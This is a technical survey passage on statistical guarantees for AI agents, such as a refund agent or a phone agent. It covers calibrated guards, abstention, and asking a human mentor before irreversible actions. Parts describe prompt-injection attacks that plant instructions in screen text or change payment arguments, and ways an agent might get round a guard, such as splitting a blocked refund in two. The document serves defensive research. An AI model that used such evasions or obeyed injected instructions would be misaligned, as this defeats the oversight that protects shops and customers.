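The tools in these runs only read information. An agent that issues refunds can't pay a customer three times to check whether its runs agree, so the shop would have to compare proposed payments or run the agent in a simulated copy of the shop's systems.

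Counting whole sequences also fails on longer tasks, where almost every run differs somewhere. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this counting predicted success no better than chance when agents worked with many apps. Their method compares actions only when different runs reach the same situation. In one household task, five of ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Both runs made the same choice in 20 of the 45 possible pairs, so that situation has a consistency of 0.44. The method averages these values over the runs, giving more weight to situations that many runs reached.

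Across three models and three kinds of task, Ma and colleagues' score had an average AUROC of 0.81. It did worst on online shopping, at 0.64 to 0.72, partly because some agents repeatedly made the same wrong purchase. Stated confidence averaged 0.77 and beat all six older consistency measures. In Mehta's comparison, however, agreement clearly beat stated confidence, 0.65 to 0.74 against 0.48 to 0.55. A shop therefore has to test both scores on its own requests.

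### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A system can also update its score while the model is still reasoning, and stop once success looks unlikely. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a right answer a value of 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention a value the user picks. After each word or word fragment, the system estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, given the text so far. If abstaining is worth 0.4, the system stops as soon as this chance falls below 40%.

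If the estimates are exact, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, because it abstains, which is worth 0.4, only when continuing is worth less than that. It also never does worse on average than applying the same threshold once, before the model starts writing.

Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule is the best possible when the estimates are exact, the objective omits the common training penalty for straying from a reference model, and the model is already the best possible among those that always answer. The last condition is extreme. If each finished answer is either right or wrong, such a model writes a right answer whenever one exists, so it needs to abstain only when none does.

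An ordinary model can sometimes do better by waiting before it abstains. Suppose the chance of success is 30%, success is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0.4, and the next step will reveal whether the approach works. Taking that step, and abstaining only if the approach fails, has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, compared with 0.4 for abstaining now.

*OS-Pruner* (2026) finds a similar problem in deciding when a model should stop reasoning and give its current answer. In its example, a fixed threshold has to treat two lines of reasoning alike because they currently look equally likely to be right, even though one is a step away from the correct answer and the other is about to generate a lot of useless text.

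In practice, Davidov and colleagues estimate the chance of success with a small network that reads the model's activations. They train it on finished solutions, labelling every point in each one by whether the final answer was right. On olympiad maths problems, the small model Phi-3-mini was right 16% of the time without abstaining. When it answered only 10% of the problems, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. These are measured accuracies, so to guarantee an error rate, a shop would still calibrate the whole stopping procedure on fresh labelled cases.

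Asking the model for its confidence partway through a run works less well. When Kaddour and colleagues did this with coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of runs, and it fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones.

### Consistently and confidently wrong

Suppose the refund agent counts the return period from the order date, but the shop's policy counts it from delivery. When a parcel arrives late, the agent may deny a valid return in ten out of ten runs and assign the denial a high probability each time. Agreement is then perfect and the entropy over meanings is zero, as they would be for an easy request that the agent gets right.

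Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that when Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions, a large group of its answers had zero entropy. Some were right and some were wrong, so no entropy threshold could separate them. A classifier on the model's activations often gave the wrong answers higher risk scores than the right ones. Entropy was still a better score than the classifier for two of the four models tested, and combining the two generally worked best, except on the hardest medical questions.

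When entropy was the confidence score for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the error rate fell below 15% only when the model answered very few of them. Thresholds tuned for stricter error targets missed those targets by a wide margin on new questions. Phillips and colleagues set these thresholds without a binomial bound. If they had used one, they would usually have found no acceptable threshold for such a score.

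In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked only at answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95%. Wrong answers given with this much confidence were 10 to 35 times as common in models trained as assistants as in the same models before that training. When the assistants answered again, they repeated 68% of these errors. The table shows how well each score separated right from wrong answers within this group.

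| Score | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the model's word-by-word predictions | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Classifiers trained on the activations of several versions of Mistral-7B did better, scoring 0.73 to 0.82, though on a different sample of confident answers. Word-by-word entropy is still somewhat informative because a model can spread the last few percent of probability in different ways. But using this entropy to abstain on the least certain fifth of confident answers raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

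A model can also be confidently wrong about facts it knows. In *HACK* (2025), models were highly certain of 9% to 43% of their false answers about such facts, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Newer models also make confident errors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol judged whether texts contained false statements. It was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions, including 69% of its errors.

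A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Before the coding agents started work, Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether the agents would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models reviewed finished code with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those. An ordinary program that counts the days from delivery would be a better check on the refund agent's mistake about dates than another language model.

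## Extending a guarantee from one answer to a run of actions

The guarantees so far cover single decisions, but a refund agent may take many steps on one ticket. It may find the customer, open the order, read the policy, look at a photo, pay the refund and write a reply. This sequence is a run, and one bad step can lose the shop money.

### Why step guarantees do not add up

If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Keeping that chance at 1% for the whole run would require an error rate of about 0.02% per step. Conformal risk control needs at least 4,999 calibration cases to guarantee a rate that low, and the binomial bound needs about 15,000 decisions without an error.

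The errors may not be independent, though. With the same error rate per step, the chance of at least one error in the run is only 1% if the errors always occur together, for example because one misread policy spoils every step, and 50% if they never do.

Dependence also undermines exchangeability. The agent's fifth step depends on its first four, so the shop can't treat the steps of a run as if their order didn't matter. If the shop calibrates on 2,000 steps from 100 runs, it may have little more information than 100 separate cases would give.

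A guard adds another difficulty, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Suppose the shop calibrates on logs from an unguarded agent, and the guard then blocks a $90 refund. The agent might try two refunds of $45, or issue a voucher instead. The logs contain no such attempts, because nothing blocked the agent.

Timing matters too. An agent that pays the wrong customer at step 8 and hands the ticket to staff at step 9 has abstained, but too late to prevent the payment.

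### Calibrated steps, uncalibrated runs

Confidence in an agent's steps is calibrated if it matches how often they succeed, so that nine in ten steps with 90% confidence succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* to show that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides both steps of a two-step run. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25% confidence in the run. But the run's true chance of success is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

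For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the exact formula is:

chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the refund agent identifies the right customer 90% of the time and makes the right decision 90% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that it gets both right is 81%. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 85.5%. If the shop doesn't know the correlation, it knows only that the chance is between 80% and 90%.

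Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the success rate of the whole run if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. But few runs may reach the late steps without an error, which leaves little data for estimating those rates. If 5% of the remaining error-free runs fail at each step, only 77 of 1,000 runs are still free of errors after 50 steps. The calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that can retry a failed search.

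Lin and colleagues found that in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, both models they tested were more likely to succeed at a step when all the earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore underestimated the share of error-free runs for all runs longer than a few steps. In chains of questions without a simulated environment, they found a small dependence between steps in only one of four conditions, and its margin of error barely excluded zero.

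This kind of dependence makes multiplying the step confidences too pessimistic, so it can't explain why an agent greatly overestimates its chance of finishing a run. The step confidences themselves are a more likely cause. In runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

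### A limit for each action

The most direct extension of conformal risk control treats each proposed action as a case. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this to guard an agent that operates a phone.

1. The system freezes the user's goal and treats any text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction.
2. The agent proposes an action, such as tapping "Send".
3. A trained model, the Guardian, scores the risk of that action from the goal, the screen and the recent history.
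4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone carries out the action.
5. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the problem and decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent think again.

Conformal risk control sets the threshold, with a loss of 1 whenever the guard lets a harmful action through. With a 1% budget, the formula limits these harmful actions to 1% of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues write that it limits them to 1% of the actions the agent carries out on its own, but the harmful share of those actions can be higher, just as selective risk can exceed the joint error rate.

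With a 5% budget and 1,075 test actions, the guard let through 90% of the actions, and the harmful actions it let through made up 2.4% of the total. The paper calls these 1,075 actions both a holdout set and a calibration pool, so they may not be a fresh test. Five fixed thresholds also stayed within the budget, allowing less harm and slightly fewer actions. The calibrated threshold therefore used more of the budget, but the test doesn't show that a fixed threshold would have exceeded it.

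Freezing the user's goal made a clearer difference. Without it, calibration had to lower the threshold from 0.952 to 0.378 to stay within the same budget. A worse Guardian leads to more blocked actions, just as a poor confidence score leads to more abstentions on single answers.

The theorem covers the threshold but not what the Diagnostician does with blocked actions. In a comparison of two versions of the Diagnostician, the harm rate with the better one was 5.67% at the calibrated threshold, over the 5% budget. The Diagnostician probably let some blocked actions through.

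Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. A third of the harmful tasks are requests the agent should refuse, a third contain planted instructions on the screen, and a third are prone to honest mistakes, such as choosing the wrong recipient. The table shows results on the harmful tasks.

| | Unguarded base agent | With CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate (harmful actions carried out, as a share of all steps) | 3.58% | 4.37% |
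| "Goal achievement" (share of steps carried out) | 44% | 80% |
| Harmful share of the steps carried out | 6.42% | 5.34% |

The guarded agent did slightly more harm per step, because it carried out many more steps. The paper's appendix defines "goal achievement" as the share of steps carried out, not as finishing the task. A higher share isn't necessarily better on tasks designed to lead to harm.

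Some of the published figures also contradict the definitions. For GPT-5 mini, the harmful share of the steps carried out is 0.34%, and the harm rate over all steps is 0.40%. The first figure can't be lower than the second, because the two have the same numerator and the first has a smaller denominator.

None of these results tests the theorem, because people wrote the Phone-Harm tasks separately from the calibration data. The guard does seem to interfere little with ordinary use, since it interrupted only 0.4% of steps in the benchmark's harmless tasks. On 20 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, the guarded agent completed eight and the unguarded one six, a difference too small to show an improvement.

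Annotators judged each action from the goal, the screen and the proposed action, without seeing what followed, so their labels don't cover harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. Feng and colleagues also keep all the steps of an episode in the same data split, which keeps near-copies of calibration steps out of the test set but doesn't make the steps within an episode exchangeable.

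Even if the guarantee held exactly, a 1% limit on harm per action would allow harm in up to 12% of 12-action refund runs. All of that harm could fall on the one action that moves money, making 12% of payments wrong.

### A limit for each argument

The same averaging problem occurs inside a single action. A payment call has arguments such as an account, an amount and a message. Text from a customer's email may shape the message but should never set the account. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) study attacks that hide instructions in text the agent reads. They count a violation when such text changes an argument against the user's wishes and the guard allows it.

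They sort arguments by role. "Target" arguments, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of all arguments in their data. Out of 1,000 arguments, a 1% average budget permits 10 violations, and an attacker has an incentive to aim all 10 at the 120 targets. The violation rate would then be 8.3% among the arguments where violations matter most. In general, if a role makes up a share p of the arguments, an average budget of α allows a violation rate of up to α/p in that role.

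This also happened on InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks. A guard with a 10% average budget had an overall violation rate of only 2.9%, but it let through every attacked target argument.

Rahman and colleagues instead calibrate a separate threshold for each role, using only past arguments with that role. The score compares how closely an argument resembles the untrusted text with how closely it resembles the user's request. If an argument fails the check, the system restores a trusted value where it has one, and otherwise abstains or asks for help. With a 2% budget, violations in target arguments stayed at or below 0.3% on all six models tested.

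Each role needs enough calibration cases. The calibration sets held 145 to 531 target arguments per model, which is enough for a 1% budget. Credentials, such as passwords, appeared at most 22 times in any calibration set, and sometimes not at all. By the formula for the minimum budget, even 22 cases can't support a budget below 1/23, or 4.3%. Pooling all six models gives only about 91 credentials, but the binomial bound requires 299 error-free cases for a 1% limit at 95% confidence.

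Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate credentials together with targets and commands. The 1% limit then applies to the whole group, so the violation rate for credentials alone could again be much higher. They observed no credential violations, but this is weak evidence because there were so few cases.

This kind of protection greatly reduced the amount of work completed. The table shows averages over the six models. "Simple thresholds" is a defence modelled on an earlier system, PACT, which also checks individual arguments.

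| | No defence | Simple thresholds | Separate calibration by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed, rejecting suspicious calls | 35.1% | 27.2% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed, restoring trusted values | 35.1% | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| Harmless arguments blocked or changed | 0% | 6.6% | 30.6% |

These figures come from recorded runs. Rahman and colleagues did not let the agents continue after a block, so the results leave out any recoveries or new mistakes that might have followed. The guarantee doesn't cover choosing the wrong tool, leaving out an action or making calls in the wrong order. For example, a refund agent could send the right amount to the right account before checking whether the customer was eligible.

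The violation rate also depends on how common attacks are, because the calculation includes arguments that nobody attacked. In the benchmarks, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of target arguments. If a shop sees attacks on only 1% of target arguments, a guard that stops none of them still meets a 1% budget. The shop can instead calibrate on attacked arguments alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are.

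### A limit for each run

Dependence between steps is not a problem if each complete run is treated as a single case. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates complete runs this way.

1. Collect complete past runs, and have people or reliable checks label each one as a failure if any step in it failed.
2. Give each step a risk score between 0 and 1, using only information available while the agent is working.
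3. Combine the scores into one for the run, 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T), where S₁ to S_T are the scores of its T steps.
4. Accept a run if its combined score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise intervene.
5. Use conformal risk control to choose the threshold, with a loss of 1 for each failed run that the system accepts.

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 give a combined score of 0.316. The guarantee doesn't require the steps to be independent, although the formula appears to assume it, because the system uses the score only to rank runs. Long runs may have the most interventions, since 50 steps scoring only 0.05 each combine to 0.92.

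Under the theorem, the chance that a new run fails and is still accepted is at most α, on average over calibration sets. The proof is the usual one for conformal risk control, with runs in place of answers. The loss depends on the complete run, so the steps within a run can affect one another in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. For the refund agent, a 1% budget would limit accepted failures to an average of 1% of tickets, rather than 1% of actions.

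The combined score can only rise as a run continues, so the system can stop as soon as the score passes the threshold and still reject exactly the runs it would have rejected at the end. But Opoku and Banahene count every interrupted run as a loss of zero, which makes sense for an assistant that withholds a bad answer but not for a refund agent that has already paid the wrong customer. The theorem also doesn't account for any failure that follows if the system responds to a high score by searching again or calling a safer tool.

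A shop could fix the problem with payments by setting the loss to 1 if a harmful commit action happened before the system stopped, or if the system accepted a failed run. A stricter threshold stops runs sooner and so never raises this loss, which means conformal risk control still applies. The shop would need complete unguarded runs for calibration, preferably from a simulated copy of its systems. It would also have to check the score before every commit action and leave each stopped ticket with staff.

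With a target of 8%, Opoku and Banahene tested their method on an agent that retrieves encyclopedia passages and calls a counting tool, without a commercial language model. Halfway through, they made the tasks much harder.

| Method | Accepted failures after the change | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on the final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| Calibrate on whole runs | 22.9% | not stated |
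| Calibrate on whole runs, weighted for drift | 5.5% | 86.4% |

Calibrating on the final answer misses failures such as a fluent answer that rests on an unsupported passage. The theorem covers only the plain whole-run method, which missed the target by a wide margin once the runs were no longer exchangeable. The weighted version met the target mainly by intervening, and accepted only 13.6% of runs. If its 5.5% failure rate is a share of all runs, as the definition of the loss implies, about 40% of the accepted runs failed.

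The method also includes an alarm that can go off during a run. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system is exceeding its risk limit. If the risk is within the limit, the bets don't make money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Raising the alarm at $20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however often the system checks, but it doesn't limit how many bad runs the alarm misses. The alarm also requires the actual losses as they occur, while a working agent usually has only risk scores.

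In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks a model the same question several times and certifies how often its most common answer is right. GPT-4.1 had a reliability level of 94.6% on grade-school maths. Although the title refers to AI agents, all the experiments use single questions, so the figure doesn't apply to runs of actions.

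### When the agent itself changes

All these thresholds rely on data from the agent the shop calibrated. If the shop retrains the agent to settle more tickets itself, the old cases no longer represent its behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the new agent can depart from an old one whose risk is already acceptable. The shop may know exactly how likely each version is to take each action, even though it doesn't know how customers will respond to the new agent.

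A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the old policy's probability, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The result is the old policy when β is small enough and the new policy when β is large enough.

Suppose the old refund agent pays 20% of damage claims and asks staff about the rest, while the new one pays 90%. If 5% of payments are wrong and asking is never an error, the cap has the following effect.

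| β | Claims paid | Claims passed to staff | Error rate over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 80% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 4.5 or more | 90% | 10% | 4.5% |

The shop can estimate these error rates from the old agent's records. At a β of 0.75 the agent pays three times as many claims as before, so each old payment counts three times. If 10 of 1,000 old claims ended in a wrong payment, the estimated error rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

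The method starts with a small β and increases it step by step. At each value, it reweights the old cases in this way and adds an allowance that treats the new case as a certain error. It stops when the result exceeds the budget and keeps the last β that stayed within it. With a 3% budget, the allowance would keep β somewhat below 0.75.

The theorem limits the expected loss to α plus a term that grows with how much the chosen β would change if one calibration case were different. For a loss of 0 or 1 and an α of 3%, an average relative change of 1% raises the limit to about 4%. The exact weights take too much computation when the data come from several earlier policies, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

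The experiments covered two kinds of task. In one, a learner chose which data points to collect while avoiding forbidden ones. The method kept violations at the 20% target on three datasets, and in some cases the learner's predictions were better than without the limit. In the other, a small language model proposed sequences in a test problem modelled on biomolecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals broke the problem's rules. Limits on violations above 60% slightly improved the results, because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such limits would be far too loose for refunds, so the experiments support the method more as a way to control behaviour than as a safety measure for agents.

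A third experiment, on medical questions, used a related method that leaves the policy unchanged and sets a threshold for deleting doubtful claims from an answer. The method limits the share of remaining claims that are false. Ordinary conformal risk control can't limit this share, for the same reason it can't limit selective risk. The method starts at the safest threshold, tries looser ones, and stops at the first failure. It met its targets and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

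Policy control would be difficult to apply to a refund agent. The shop needs the probability of each action under both policies, which a commercial model may not provide. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, but a new policy that acts differently at step 3 faces different situations at step 4. Treating the whole run as one action would avoid this problem, but small differences then multiply. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each of 50 steps, it is 117 times as likely to produce the whole run. Finally, the method draws proposals and discards some of them, but the shop can't discard a run that has already paid a customer.

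### Debates and repeated searches

When several models debate a question before the system acts, their combined answer is the natural thing to calibrate. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues) averages the probabilities that three models state after debating and applies conformal prediction to the average. The system acts if the prediction set has one member, passes the case on if the set has several, and sends the case for review if the set is empty.

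With α at 5%, this stopped the system from acting in 81.9% of the cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer. As with any rule for acting on single-member sets, the coverage guarantee doesn't directly limit the error rate among the decisions the system makes.

Other agents search for information several times before they answer. Giving each turn its own 5% error budget would not keep the overall error rate at 5%, because the agent has several chances to stop at the wrong moment. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides one budget among the turns. After each turn the model writes several answers, and it stops if they agree closely enough. Otherwise it searches again, up to a fixed number of turns.

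The final prediction set should contain the right answer if any of the model's attempts found it, and "Can't Answer" if none did. The method met its coverage targets with fewer turns. It suits an agent that only reads, since an unnecessary search takes time but does no harm.

### Weighting old cases for new conditions

If conditions change in a known way, the shop can give more weight to the past cases that resemble current ones. Suppose gift returns made up 10% of 2,000 calibration cases but make up half of January's requests. Each past gift return then gets a weight of 5, and every other case gets 0.56.

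Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 720, so the 2,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 720 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't help when a type of return has no past cases or when gift returns themselves have become riskier.

CORA applies this idea to phone apps, but Feng and colleagues don't claim it fully restores the guarantee. Opoku and Banahene weight whole runs by their similarity to current ones. Their theorem requires the measured risk to be below the target by a margin that depends on the effective sample size, and it adds a term for any remaining difference between old and new runs. In the test with the counting tool, the average effective sample size was about 321. At 95% confidence, with only four candidate thresholds, the margin would be 8.3 percentage points,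 which is more than the 8% target itself. The theorem therefore could not have certified the result, even though the measured risk was below the target.

Rahman and colleagues give a simple limit for a threshold that is used without weights and stays fixed while conditions change. The risk is at most α plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. A distance of 5% turns a 1% limit into 6%. This limit can greatly overstate the risk. In one test where the score gradually became less reliable, a fixed threshold for each role stayed within a 2% budget until the distance reached about 41%. Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new conditions removes the distance term.

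The table compares these guarantees.

| Unit | Quantity bounded | Main assumption | What voids the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action (Feng and colleagues) | Harmful actions carried out, as a share of all proposed actions | Exchangeable actions | New kinds of task; dependence between steps; later release of blocked actions |
| Single argument (Rahman and colleagues) | Violations that the guard allows, as a share of all arguments with that role | Exchangeable arguments within each role | New attacks that change the scores; too few cases of a role |
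| Whole run (Opoku and Banahene) | Failed runs that the system accepts, as a share of all runs | Exchangeable complete runs | A changed agent, tool or mix of requests; harm before an interruption falls outside the limit |
| Changed policy (Prinster and colleagues) | Average loss under the new policy, with an allowance for instability | A safe old policy, known action probabilities and a stable mix of situations | New situations; wrong or unavailable probabilities |
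| Debate (Wang and colleagues) | Prediction sets that miss the right answer | Exchangeable questions | New kinds of question; changes to the models or the debate |
| Search over several turns (Zhou and colleagues) | Final sets that lack the right answer, or lack "Can't Answer" when no attempt was right | Exchangeable questions and a fixed search procedure | New kinds of question; changes to the search tool |
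| Runs weighted for drift (Opoku and Banahene) | Failed runs that the system accepts, with an added term for remaining drift | Similar runs carry similar risk | Failures that the similarity measure misses; too small an effective sample |

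## Asking for help before irreversible actions

Weighting past cases doesn't help when none of them resembles the new one, and an average error rate means little when a single error can't be undone. An agent that deletes a shop's only copy of its order records can't make up for it by handling the next thousand tickets well. Another body of theory drops the exchangeability assumption and lets the agent ask a person what to do. Most of its guarantees compare the agent's performance with that person's over a whole run.

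### Why trial and error fails

Learning theory usually measures an agent by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. A typical guarantee is that average regret per step goes to zero as the run gets longer. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two environments for which no algorithm can guarantee this in both. In the first, action A earns a reward of one per step, while action B puts the agent permanently in a state with no reward. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by taking an action that might trap it in the zero-reward state.

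Kosoy calls the worthless state a trap. Many guarantees assume no traps exist. Others assume the agent is reset after each episode, or measure its performance in each episode from whatever state it has already reached, so an agent stuck in a trap still counts as having learned well. Algorithms built for such guarantees explore at random, and Kosoy points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

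### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, which could include a payment the shop can't recover. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action to take. The payoff is the chance that the step avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees this probability, because in practice people observe only whether a disaster occurred.

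The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run. Steps with payoffs of 99%, 98% and 100% give 97%. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

Here μₜ is the payoff at step t and xₜ is the input. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of getting through and the agent has a 95% chance, regret is four percentage points.

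The total regret has to go to zero as runs get longer, which is much harder than reducing the average regret per step. Suppose each step of a T-step run has a 1/√T chance of catastrophe. That chance shrinks as T grows, but at 10,000 steps it is still 1% per step, and the chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

The agent also needs some way to learn about inputs it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input:

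|μₜ(x, mentor's action at x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

L is a constant that limits how fast the risk can change.

### Why asking rarely is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor would certainly avoid one.

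For example, an agent might take a million steps and ask 1,000 questions, with an L of 1 and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. That range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is perfectly safe there. The other action is safe at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An answer about one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 of them. It then takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

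With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore lets the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

### What changes when the mentor's policy is learnable

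The coin tosses make the mentor's policy impossible to learn. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The class must either have a finite Littlestone dimension, or have a finite VC dimension with inputs that are "smooth", meaning that no small group of inputs is much more likely than it would be under a fixed reference distribution.

The algorithm combines a standard learning method, called Hedge, with a distance check.

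1. Start with a list of policies that approximates the class, all with equal weight.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. If a stored input close to the current one has the proposed action as its answer, take that action. Otherwise ask the mentor and store the input with the answer.

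Hedge limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm from each difference. The agent acts only if the mentor has already taken the same action on an input within some distance ε of the current one. By local generalization, the action is then at most Lε riskier than the mentor's choice. Unlike a KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, this agent may make mistakes if they are nearly harmless. The algorithm uses a smaller ε for longer planned runs, so the harm per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises.

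### When actions change what comes next

That result concerns only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment where its actions determine which states it reaches. The environment never resets, and the agent may never see the same state twice.

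The agent still acts on its own only when the current state is close to one where it asked for help and the mentor took the action the agent is proposing. Regret now compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap, every later step adds to the agent's regret.

The proof splits this regret into the reward the agent loses by reaching worse states than the mentor and the reward it loses by acting worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches. Local generalization, now applied to the probabilities of reaching each next state, keeps the agent's states close to the mentor's. The reward lost over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on total regret in the catastrophe problem. Since that bound goes to zero, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's.

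The table shows how the quantities change for a simple class, such as deadlines, when the state is one number between 0 and 1. It sets L and the unknown constants to 1 and drops smaller terms.

| Steps | Share of steps on which the agent asks | Mistakes | Extra risk per mistake | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.2% | 330 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 1 billion | 0.56% | 2,760 | 0.0032% | 8.7% |
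| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 20,700 | 0.0001% | 2.1% |

The share of questions and the total extra risk both fall far more slowly when a state has many features. With n features, they fall roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving them takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten.

### Counting questions with a three-day threshold

Suppose the shop's staff pay claims made up to 20 days after delivery and deny later ones, because late claims are more often fraudulent. The refund agent doesn't know the deadline. It acts only if staff have made the same decision on a stored case whose time between delivery and claim differs by at most three days. The example leaves out the random questions in step 2.

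| Request | Days since delivery | Proposal | Nearest stored case with that decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Pay | None | Asks; staff pay |
| 2 | 12 | Pay | Day 10 | Pays |
| 3 | 25 | Deny | None | Asks; staff deny |
| 4 | 27 | Deny | Day 25 | Denies |
| 5 | 18 | Pay | Day 10 | Asks; staff pay |
| 6 | 21 | Pay | Day 18 | Pays, but staff would have denied |
| 7 | 11 | Deny | Day 25 | Asks; staff pay |
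| 8 | 19 | Pay | Day 18 | Pays |

The agent asks for help four times in eight requests and makes one mistake. If each day changes the risk of an unrecoverable loss by at most 0.1 percentage points, that mistake adds at most 0.3 points.

Questions become rarer as the stored cases fill up the range. When the agent asks about a proposal that turns out to be right, the new case is at least four days from every stored case with the same decision. Between day 0 and day 30 there is room for only six such "pay" cases and three "deny" cases, so the agent asks at most nine questions of this kind, however many requests arrive. A one-day threshold would raise the limit to 16 and reduce the extra risk per mistake to 0.1 points. Request 7 falls outside this limit because the agent proposed a denial even though day 11 is close to a paid case. Only the number of wrong proposals limits such questions.

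The number of stored cases needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If the threshold is a tenth of each feature's range, one feature requires roughly 10 stored cases, two require roughly 100, and ten require roughly 10 billion.

### Asking when the worst plausible world is bad

In earlier proposals, the agent decides when to ask by using Bayesian beliefs about how the world works instead of distances. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that keeps its most probable world-models, enough to cover a share β of its belief, and picks the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. It asks a mentor for help when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and at random times when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

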